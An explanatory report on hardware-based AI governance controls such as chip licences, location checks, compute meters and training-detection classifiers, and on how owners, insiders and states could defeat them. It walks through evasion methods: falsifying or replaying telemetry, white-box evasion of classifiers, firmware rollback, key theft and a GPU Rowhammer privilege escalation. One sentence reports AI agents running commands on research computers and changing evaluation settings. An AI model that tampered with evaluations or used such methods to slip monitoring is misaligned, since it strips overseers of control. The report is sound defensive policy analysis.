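# Tampering with AI governance hardware: how software, firmware and silicon safeguards hold up against insiders and states

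## The safeguards, the three layers and the attackers

AI governance hardware is computing equipment with built-in controls on how it can be used. Most proposals concern the specialised data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The controls include licences that a chip needs to keep working, checks of its location, meters that count its computations, and signed reports of the software it runs. Researchers and legislators have proposed these safeguards to enforce export rules, check what developers report about their largest training runs, and verify future agreements between states.

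Chips attract this interest because they are scarce physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that only a few companies design and manufacture advanced chips, and that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A safeguard on those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. But the people it constrains would have the chips in their possession and may want to defeat it. How hard that would be depends on where in the machine the safeguard sits, and on what they can spend and risk.

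### A chip that needs a licence

Suppose a company buys 10,000 AI chips on condition that it renews a digital licence for each chip every day. A year later the regulator stops issuing licences, perhaps because the company has broken an export rule, but the company wants to keep the chips running.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how such a chip could work. The chip first generates a nonce, a number used only once. The company sends the nonce to the regulator, and if the regulator approves, it returns a licence, which is a signed message valid only for that nonce. A circuit on the chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to a stored usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops performing a small task that the rest of the chip needs to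 compute correctly. The circuit is therefore a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless somebody keeps approving its use. Petrie prefers this to a remote "off" command because a regulator cannot reliably get a signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

A chip without a valid licence can be slowed down instead of shut off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues note that it unlocks certain functions of a chip once the customer has bought a licence for them.

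All of these schemes rely on digital signatures. The regulator generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the text of a licence. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that text with that private key, and changing even one character of the text makes the check fail. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out a valid signature from the public key alone. A private key that a vendor or regulator uses to mark licences or program code as genuine is called a signing key.

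The chip therefore needs to store only the public key, which an owner can read but cannot use to write licences. The owner could, however, replace the regulator's public key with their own and then issue licences to themselves, so the key must be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie's design wires it into the circuit.

A signature stops the company from inventing a licence, and the nonce stops it from using a genuine one twice. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about one in 10^25. O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler method, which is to number the licences and have the chip reject any number lower than the last one it used. To keep the company from sharing one licence among many chips, the regulator can write into each licence the permanent identity number of the chip it is for.

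These measures protect the message, but the company may do better to attack the parts that act on it, such as the meter that counts down the allowance or the mechanism that stops the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list both as targets and add that an owner might interfere while the chip is switched off.

### The four functions

Licensing enforces a rule directly, while the other three functions that researchers have proposed mostly supply evidence that a regulator or vendor can act on.

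A location check establishes roughly where a chip is. Servers at known places send the chip a fresh number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and each server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a hundredth of a second came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The main use would be to find chips that smugglers have moved out of the country the seller had permission to ship them to.

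A compute meter measures how much work a chip has done, in clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moved to and from memory. Interest in metering comes from laws with numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Ansari observes that regulators have no independent technical means of checking such figures and rely on developers' own reports.

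The fourth function, workload attestation, gives an outside party a signed account of what a chip is running. A developer might use it to show that a model went through a required safety test, or that a prohibited dataset was not used in training, without handing over the model or the data.

These functions depend on one another. A licence for a fixed amount of computation is only as reliable as the meter that measures it. A location check depends on a private key that only the chip holds. An owner who extracts the key can load it into a second device, leave that device in the permitted country to answer the servers, and run the original chip somewhere else. Regulators could also combine functions, for instance by withholding licences from any chip that fails its location check.

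### From power-on to the cloud account

An AI server contains at least two computers that start separately. The host is an ordinary server with a central processor and a network connection. The AI chip sits inside the host and has its own small processors, which manage start-up and the flow of work.

When an AI chip powers on, it first runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. The chip also holds keys that the vendor, the company that designs and sells it, burned into one-way fuses during production. The code and keys form the root of trust. Every later check depends on them, and nothing verifies them beforehand.

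The fixed code then fetches the firmware, the low-level program that runs the chip's internal processors, and starts it only if the vendor's signature is valid. The firmware can check the next component in the same way, and so on up the chain. This process is called secure boot. According to Ansari, the H100 already has it, starting from keys fused at manufacture. A successful secure boot shows that the vendor approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but firmware with a serious flaw will still start normally if its signature is genuine.

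Meanwhile, an operating system starts on the host and loads the driver, the program through which the host sends work to the AI chip. Applications run on top of these. The host may have its own form of secure boot, but if a company owns the server, the company's administrators decide which operating system it accepts.

If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider adds one more level. It controls the customer's account, allocates chips to it, records their use for billing and can suspend the account. Ansari classes this as a safeguard that is already deployable, but notes that it does not reach companies that run their own chips.

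| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boot code and fused keys | Start the chip and check the firmware | The vendor and its manufacturers before sale, nobody afterwards without altering the chip |
| Chip firmware | Runs the chip's internal processors | The vendor, by signing a new version; the operator usually decides when to install it |
| Operating system and driver | Run the host and pass work to the chip | The operator's administrators |
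| Application | Trains or runs the AI model | Anyone with permission to run programs on the host |
| Cloud account | Grants and records access to rented machines | The cloud provider, and the customer within limits that the provider sets |

The operator in this table is the party that owns or runs the machine. All of the checks so far happen inside the machine, where a distant regulator cannot see them. Attestation reports the results to the regulator. As each component loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes. The regulator sends a nonce, a number used only once. The chip signs the nonce and the fingerprints with a private key that no other chip has, and the regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a report saved when the machine was running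 approved software. The fingerprints describe the software at the moment it loaded, so they may not reveal later changes in the chip's memory.

### Three layers

Safeguards fall into three layers according to what it takes to change them. A software-only safeguard runs in the operating system, the driver or the cloud account, and whoever administers that system can change it. A firmware-bound safeguard runs in code that the chip loads only if the vendor has signed it. A hardware-enforced safeguard is part of the chip's circuits or of a protective enclosure around the chip, and removing it requires physically altering the circuits or the enclosure.

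If the licence check is in the driver, an administrator at the company with the 10,000 chips can install a driver that lacks it. If the check is in the firmware, an edited copy will not start because it no longer matches the vendor's signature. The company then needs a signing key, a flaw in the genuine firmware, or a way to disturb the chip while it checks the signature. If the check is in the circuits, the company has to defeat the circuits themselves. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version of the off-switch as the quickest to deploy. The 2025 design moves the check into thousands of small circuits because a skilled physical attack on a single point might defeat a firmware version.

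Real systems mix the layers. Nvidia's H100 already has hardware counters for operations and memory traffic. Ansari considers them weaker against a determined opponent than the two other proposed ways to meter computation, because firmware interfaces give access to them and Nvidia's engineers built them to find faults in programs. A location check can combine a key held in silicon, a reply composed by firmware, and timing software on distant servers, and an attacker can target whichever part is easiest.

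The usual terms obscure these differences. Policy writing commonly uses "hardware-enabled mechanism", which O'Gara and colleagues apply to any mechanism that relies on functions embedded in the hardware, including some that a vendor could add by updating firmware or drivers. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, uses an equally broad term. It would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026: "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic visits by auditors would count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

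The public argument over the bill has been about whether chipmakers can build the safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November 2026, when the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, its cosponsor Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster is right, a location check satisfies the definition whether Nvidia builds it in a driver or in silicon, and the two present very different obstacles to a smuggler.

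The stronger safeguards also take longer to develop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to produce chips with adequate physical protection. It suggested that firmware updates could introduce an early form of licensing in the meantime. Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms, similarly judged that controls on cloud accounts are deployable now, software-based location checks are nearly ready, and on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research.

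### Five ways to defeat a safeguard

The simplest way to defeat a safeguard is administrative override, in which someone with legitimate control of a machine uses that control to switch the safeguard off, replace it or feed it false information. Such a person is an insider, meaning anyone at the operator, the vendor or the regulator who misuses legitimate access. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) also treats an AI model as an insider when it is an agent that can run commands and edit files on its host, because it then runs alongside the software that constrains it.

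Corporate compromise occurs when an organisation that the safeguard relies on fails or works against it. A vendor might sign firmware that omits the licence check, a regulator's employee might issue licences to the wrong company, or someone might steal a signing key from either organisation. The chip then accepts the firmware or licence, as it was designed to, because the signature is genuine.

Hardware tampering is physical interference with the chip or its surroundings. In glitching, an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or shines light on it, at a chosen moment so that the chip skips or misreads a check. Attackers can also cut and reconnect individual wires with a focused ion beam, or recover secret keys by measuring the chip's power consumption while it calculates.

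Supply-chain interference happens before the owner receives the chip. Someone involved in its design or manufacture inserts a hardware trojan, a hidden change that lets a later user evade the safeguard. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

The licence system fails if its cryptography fails, even if every circuit works correctly and every employee is honest. This would happen if someone found a way to compute signatures without the signing key, or if the chip's nonces turned out to be predictable. Petrie suggests building several kinds of check into each chip, some with different algorithms and some with no cryptography, so that one discovery does not defeat them all.

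A developer can also evade a rule while leaving the safeguard intact. Ansari cites a calculation for BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. A developer could in theory have split the work into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each and placed them with different cloud providers. Every meter would have given a correct reading, but no single reading would have shown the total. The remedy is for providers to share information with each other, since better protection of the chips would not help.

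### When the owner is the attacker

In ordinary computer security, the owner, the administrator and the vendor are on the same side, and security measures protect the owner's data and control of the machine from outsiders. With a governance safeguard, however, the users of the chips may themselves be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent a safeguard, including a company that simply wants to avoid a regulation.

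The reversal weakens much of the protection that chips already have. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. The H100's secure boot and attestation were designed to let several customers share one cloud machine without seeing each other's data. A RAND report quoted by Ansari concludes that these features do not protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

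An owner in possession of the chip can also disconnect it from the internet, and can buy spare chips to practise on and destroy. An owner who wants to escape a licence has a strong incentive to refuse security updates, because the flaws they repair may make escape possible. A bank, by contrast, installs updates because such flaws might cost it money. CNAS therefore proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating until it has current firmware.

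A regulator can be an attacker too. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the licensing circuits to shut down legitimate work or extract the owner's data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying an AI agreement between rival states, assumes that the inspected and inspecting parties each have the best offensive hackers in the world. It considers either party unlikely to rely on a commercial vendor to resist a foreign government, let alone the vendor's own.

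### Scales for measuring attackers

Security specialists judge a safeguard's strength against a particular attacker. Four descriptions of attackers recur in this field, and they measure different things.

CNAS distinguishes three contexts by how much attackers spend and how much they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial context, they spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they spend very large sums and are "indifferent" to discovery.

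RAND (2024) measures resources. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* asked what it would take to stop thieves from copying the numerical parameters of an AI model, and sorted their operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the levels with these definitions:

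| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Access and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
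| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to save licensing costs or avoid reporting. They mostly use logical attacks, by modifying weakly protected firmware, exploiting errors in the licence check or disguising their workloads. Tier 2 consists of well-funded non-state groups working from permissive jurisdictions. They can buy equipment for glitching or for measuring power consumption, though they would use it selectively. Tier 3 consists of states with semiconductor laboratories, which can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari thinks this work is too slow and expensive to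 repeat on thousands of chips, and considers supply-chain interference the more serious threat from states.

Petrie names only two actors. The primary one is a clandestine project outside government, with a budget of around $1 billion and significant hardware expertise. It wants to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. The more ambitious case is a state that unlocks chips openly and may have helped make them or may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

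The scales can be mapped on to one another only roughly. The placements below follow from the definitions and are approximate.

| Attacker | RAND level | CNAS context | Ansari's tier | Petrie's actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who abuses an administrator's password | OC3, as an insider | Minimally adversarial | No exact match | None |
| Company avoiding fees or reports on its own chips | OC1 to OC4 by budget; its access has no equivalent | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Tier 1 | None |
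| Clandestine private project with smuggled chips | OC3 to OC5 by budget, without a state's support | Covertly adversarial | Tier 2 | The $1 billion project |
| State secretly breaking an agreement | OC4 or OC5 | Covertly adversarial | Tier 3 | None |
| State openly unlocking chips | OC5 | Openly adversarial | Tier 3 | The state |

The largest mismatch is in access. RAND's levels describe people trying to get into an organisation, and at the first three levels the outsiders start with no access to it. A chip's owner already has the chip and the administrator's password. A small company with $10,000 to spend has an OC2 budget but more access than RAND's definitions give an employee at OC3. A security measure that has proved adequate against OC3 thieves may therefore fail against a much poorer owner. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about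 the same, but it notes that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

Attackers' budgets are easier to compare, but they don't fully measure what an attacker can do. Petrie's private project has as much money as RAND's most capable states, but lacks their legal cover and the infrastructure they have developed over decades. RAND points out that an additional attack costs far less for a state that already employs the specialists and owns the laboratory than for a newcomer. An estimate of what an attack would cost from scratch can therefore overstate how well a safeguard protects against a state.

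RAND is the only one of the four to give figures for time. Time matters because chips lose value as newer ones appear. Petrie's calculations assume five years of licences, so an attack that takes four of those years to perfect would free the chips for only the last one.

Attackers who are otherwise identical may differ in whether they fear detection. For states, Ansari proposes a standard of tamper evidence, under which an attack on a chip leaves traces that inspectors can find later. This standard suits a covert adversary, who cheats only if unlikely to be caught, but it does little against Petrie's second actor, a state that unlocks chips openly. Both are states with the same laboratories, so Ansari's third tier groups them together. CNAS's categories separate them and are therefore the more useful guide to whether inspection can make up for imperfect chips.

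The last difference is the number of chips the attacker wants. A thief of model parameters needs only one success, since a single copy has everything of value. The company with 10,000 unlicensed chips has to unlock most of them. If finding an attack costs F and applying it to each chip costs c, then n chips cost F + n × c. If F is small, a budget of $1 billion allows up to $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips, an OC4 budget of $10 million allows $1,000, and an OC3 budget of $1 million allows $100. Ansari's judgement that no one could afford to edit thousands of chips one by one therefore holds against Petrie's $1 billion private project only if an edit costs more than about $100,000 per chip.

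Some attacks, once found, work on every device of the same kind with almost no extra effort per chip. Security specialists call these class breaks. A stolen signing key or a hardware trojan in a whole production run can have this effect. An administrator of 10,000 machines who has removed a licence check from one driver can copy the altered driver to the rest in an afternoon.

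## Software-only safeguards and administrative override

Every operating system gives some account the right to install, stop and change programs, because somebody has to be able to repair the machine. On Linux, which most AI servers run, that account is root. Root can therefore change a safeguard that runs as a program on the machine. An administrator with root access can copy an altered driver to 10,000 machines without breaking into any of them.

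Proposals for software-only safeguards mostly rely on four kinds of control. A driver limit is a rule in the driver that blocks or slows certain work. A monitoring agent is a program on the host that collects readings from the chip, such as its power draw, and sends them to a regulator or cloud provider. A classifier takes such readings and estimates whether the chip is training a model. Account controls belong to the cloud provider, which can refuse a customer, cap the number of chips it rents or suspend it. Administrative override takes a different form for each of them:

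| Control | Stop | Replace | Feed false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver limit | Switch the rule off | Install a driver without the rule | Make forbidden work resemble permitted work |
| Monitoring agent | End the program or cut its connection | Run a copy that sends invented reports | Alter the readings before the agent collects them |
| Classifier | End the program | Install a version that labels all work as permitted | Replay readings recorded during permitted work |
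| Account control | Lift the suspension | Raise the customer's limits | Enter a false identity or change the usage records |

For anyone who wants to stay hidden, sending false data is safer than stopping a control, because a regulator who expects a report every minute will notice when the reports stop. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the host's administrator can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current AI chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) add in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could replay readings from an authorised job while running a hidden one, and that no improvement to the workload classifier would then help.

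### Who the administrator is

A company that owns its servers appoints their administrators, so a software control on those servers lasts only as long as the company wants. A company that rents servers has much less power over them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the hardware operator and the cloud tenant as separate attackers for this reason. The tenant controls its own programs, but not the host's operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. If the provider runs the monitoring agent in its own part of the machine, a tenant can disguise its work but cannot stop the agent or edit the data it collects.

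The provider also keeps records that the customer never handles. Ansari lists chips allocated, hours used, network layout and power draw, which providers already collect for commercial reasons. A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. A customer who has been refused can still go to a provider in a country with looser rules. Identity checks that establish who ultimately owns a customer make it harder for a refused customer to return under another name.

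Software-only safeguards do not constrain the provider itself. Its administrators can lift a suspension, exempt an account from monitoring or change a usage record, and its managers have a commercial reason to keep large customers.

### Recognising a training run

To enforce a rule about training, a provider must first know which customers are training. Training runs data forwards through a model, then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as inference. The difference shows in a chip's power draw, memory use and temperature, so a classifier can learn to distinguish training from inference.

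The most quoted evidence that this works is weaker than it looks. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, from classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud dataset of records from a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled part of that dataset, which holds 3,430 jobs that the researchers ran and labelled themselves, all of them AI training. Classifiers had to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training, using a minute of readings, and one standard method got 93% right. Those jobs cannot be used to test whether a classifier can separate training from other work, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

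In April 2026 Ansari wrote that deliberate evasion remained untested. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published a test using a classifier to detect AI training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia chip models and recorded nine built-in readings once a second. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training, such as slowing the chip's clock or mixing training with inference, and then retrained the classifier on the disguised jobs. When trained only on undisguised jobs, the classifier caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on.

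A real evader would invent a new disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari also withheld each of their 20 families of disguise from the classifier's training in turn and tested it on the withheld family. Average accuracy was 92.2%. The classifier did best on model training spread across several chips, which it detected at least 99.6% of the time. That is encouraging because large models need many chips.

The classifier did worst against white-box attacks, in which the evader had a copy of it and could watch its output while training. These evaders escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. When Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on some white-box disguises and tested it on others, it caught 43% to 87% of them.

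They call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* disagrees, arguing that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting any classifier used between them, so the evader would receive a copy under the agreement. That seems right for treaties, which would make 43% to 87% the relevant range. A cloud provider is better placed because it can keep its classifier secret and change it without notice.

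Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also raised false alarms, labelling about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a provider checking 10,000 innocent jobs would have to investigate about 300 of them. It could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

### Measuring from outside the machine

These percentages all assume that the readings are genuine, but an owner with root access can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs protected hardware or firmware to read the counters, a key held in hardware to sign the readings, and secure boot for the monitoring program. With all three, the method would no longer be a software-only safeguard.

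An alternative is to measure something that the administrator cannot edit. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The hardest to detect trained only a small add-on to the model and hid those updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these runs when it had not been trained on examples of the method. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the parameters change raised detection to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

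Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a single meter on the facility's power supply instead of a probe on every chip, which would need inspectors in the building. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations of a data centre's power use, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. Varying the amount of work in each step hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods in these simulations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train a model equally well. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

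Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy. A regulator would send the chip a computing puzzle and time the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with undeclared work. They offer this as an indication of use, not proof. The puzzles consume power and computing time, and an owner could presumably have a spare chip of the same model answer them.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

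Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is one of the few software controls on chips that large numbers of owners have had a financial reason to defeat. In early 2021 people were buying gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a digital currency that paid them according to how many calculations their cards performed. On 18 February Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling announced a limiter that combined a classifier with a driver limit. The drivers for the new RTX 3060 card would detect features of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the mining rate by about 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

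Nvidia had considered that owners might edit the driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company: "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". Nvidia said this was because of a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which made the limiter stronger than a software-only safeguard.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) dates the first confirmed bypass of its mining limiter to 15 March. Nvidia had released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations and that, the company said, "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found numerous copies still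 online. A handshake designed to stop owners from tampering with the driver did not prevent the bypass, because Nvidia had made this driver itself.

Nvidia introduced a revised limiter and extended it to most of its gaming range that spring. This time outsiders defeated it. In August 2021 an update to a mining program called NBMiner raised limited cards from 50% of their full mining rate to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored the full rate on all but two of the limited cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* notes that an outside testing site had confirmed the result. The two exceptions had a newer version of the limiter, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90%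 LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon restored 90% of their rate.

These were class breaks, since any owner of an affected card could download the program. The attackers made mining software and had far fewer resources than a state, and they took about a year to recover the full rate on the revised cards. That delay might be useful against a smuggler whose chips are losing value, but a licence scheme meant to last five years would need a much longer one.

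### Speed, cost and repair

The limiter also shows that software, despite its weakness, might appeal to regulators because it can be revised quickly. Nvidia had a revised version on sale about three months after the first. On-chip controls could take up to four years just to develop, according to CNAS, and Ansari cites another four before enough of the new chips are in use.

Software safeguards can also work on chips already in data centres. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses counters that Nvidia has included in every chip since its Pascal generation, and reading them does not noticeably slow the work. A rival method that relies on detailed profiling tools adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. Software can be cheap too. Ansari cites an estimate that software-based location checks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

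Fast repair helps mainly in the cloud, where a provider can install a corrected agent or retrained classifier across its servers as soon as it is ready, and the customer cannot refuse the update.

### From ordinary program to administrator

A provider's controls restrict a customer only while the customer's programs stay inside their allotted memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed how a program with no special rights could get out of that memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation chip that some cloud providers also rent out.

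The attack exploits a physical weakness called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly opening one row of cells can drain charge from the next row and flip bits there. Lin and colleagues targeted a page table, which determines which parts of memory a program can reach. They arranged the chip's memory so that a flipped bit gave their program access to its own page table. The program could then rewrite the table to reach all of the chip's memory.

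In one experiment, a second program on the same chip was generating secret cryptographic keys. Each key stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 trials. Lin and colleagues then took over the host. Nvidia's driver accepted certain values from the chip without checking them, so false values gave the attackers root access. This worked even with the standard hardware filter in place, which restricts the parts of the host's memory a chip can reach.

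The demonstrated attack works only when error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, is off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented such chips with it off by default, since error correction can slow the chips by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. They suspect that an attack able to flip three or more bits at once could succeed even with error correction on, but did not demonstrate one. Data-centre chips such as the H100 use a different type of memory, on which nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer. The weakness in the driver does not depend on the model of chip, but Nvidia could repair it with an update that checks the incoming values.

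GPUBreach gives little new access to a company that owns its machines, because the company already has root. It matters for a cloud customer, or an AI agent with permission to run programs, that could not otherwise reach the provider's controls. Other research has found less severe gaps in isolation. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that one customer of a shared Nvidia GH200 could work out which language model another was running, even across hardware partitions, but could not interfere with it.

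### Two-person approval and logs

Someone who has an administrator's password needs no such attack. One employee of a cloud provider might exempt a friend's account from monitoring, or a thief might use that employee's password to do it. The insider may also be a program. OpenAI said that AI agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

Two-person approval is a common protection against a lone insider. The system accepts a sensitive change, such as lifting a suspension, only after a second authorised person approves it. Suppose a provider has 20 administrators, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help a customer cheat. There is about an 18% chance that at least one is willing, but only a 1.7% chance that at least two are. The benefit shrinks if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if one stolen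 password opens both accounts. It disappears if any administrator can switch off the approval rule alone.

A logging system records each administrative action and immediately sends a copy to a machine that different people administer, so that the person who made a change cannot erase the evidence. The log does not block any action, and it is useful only if somebody reads it. It can deter an employee who fears dismissal or prosecution, and it lets investigators find out which accounts were affected and for how long.

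Both measures assume that the organisation wants to catch the insider. If a company decides to evade a rule, it can order two administrators to approve the change and a third to alter the log. The second approval would then have to come from outside the company. Ansari describes proposals of this kind, under which a large training run could start only after several parties, possibly governments, had signed for it. No prototype exists. Designers would have to decide what happens when a party does not respond, and put the signature check where the company's own administrators could not delete it.

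## Firmware-bound safeguards: signed code, rollback protection and licences

A company's administrators cannot simply delete a check in a chip's firmware, because the chip loads only firmware that its vendor has signed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses this property in a licensing scheme that a vendor could add by update to chips it has already sold. The scheme is only a proposal, but it is detailed enough to show where an owner might attack it.

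### From licence to halt

Under offline licensing, the chip needs no network connection to check a licence. An owner could request licences by email and carry them to an isolated machine.

Each licence is a small file containing the ID of the chip it is for, a licence number and the number of clock cycles it allows. The regulator signs the file with its private key. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step, so counting cycles is close to counting hours of use. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. The H100 NVL, a version of the H100 on a plug-in card, runs at up to 1.785 billion cycles a second (Nvidia, 2024), so at top speed the licence would last about six and a half days.

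After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence and makes four checks:

1. The chip's identity number matches the one in the licence.
2. The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number, and not, for example, a negative one.
4. The signature matches the text of the licence and the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the firmware first records its number permanently and then adds the allowance to a meter. With this order, an owner who cut the power between the two steps would lose the licence rather than be able to use it twice. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does not compute.

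Honest owners would lose some licensed time, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, which could be several days of use. Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip so that work does not stop while the owner waits for a new one.

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because all AI chips can already count them. The firmware also does not need to identify the chip's workload, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to write than Nvidia's mining limiter. The rough estimates are three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. A hardware version could follow in two to four years and use the same licences, so the regulator would not have to replace its approval system.

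There is no public evidence that anyone has built the scheme since. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware-based AI licensing as nascent. In April 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had low technological readiness and no working prototypes. Intel On Demand is in commercial use, but it only unlocks extra functions and does not have to stop a hostile owner from using the whole chip. A regulator cannot build the scheme without the vendor, because only the vendor can sign the firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that manufacturers would include such licensing only if laws or treaties required it.

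### What the chip needs

The design depends on features that the chip must already have, including a signature check on firmware and rollback protection, which stops an owner from returning to an older release. Without rollback protection, an owner could install a release from before the licensing scheme. It would pass the signature check, because signatures do not expire by themselves, and it would contain no licence check.

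Nvidia calls rollback protection "ratcheting". The chip stores a minimum firmware version number in fuses, tiny links that it can burn but never restore, so the number can only rise. At start-up, the chip rejects any firmware older than that version.

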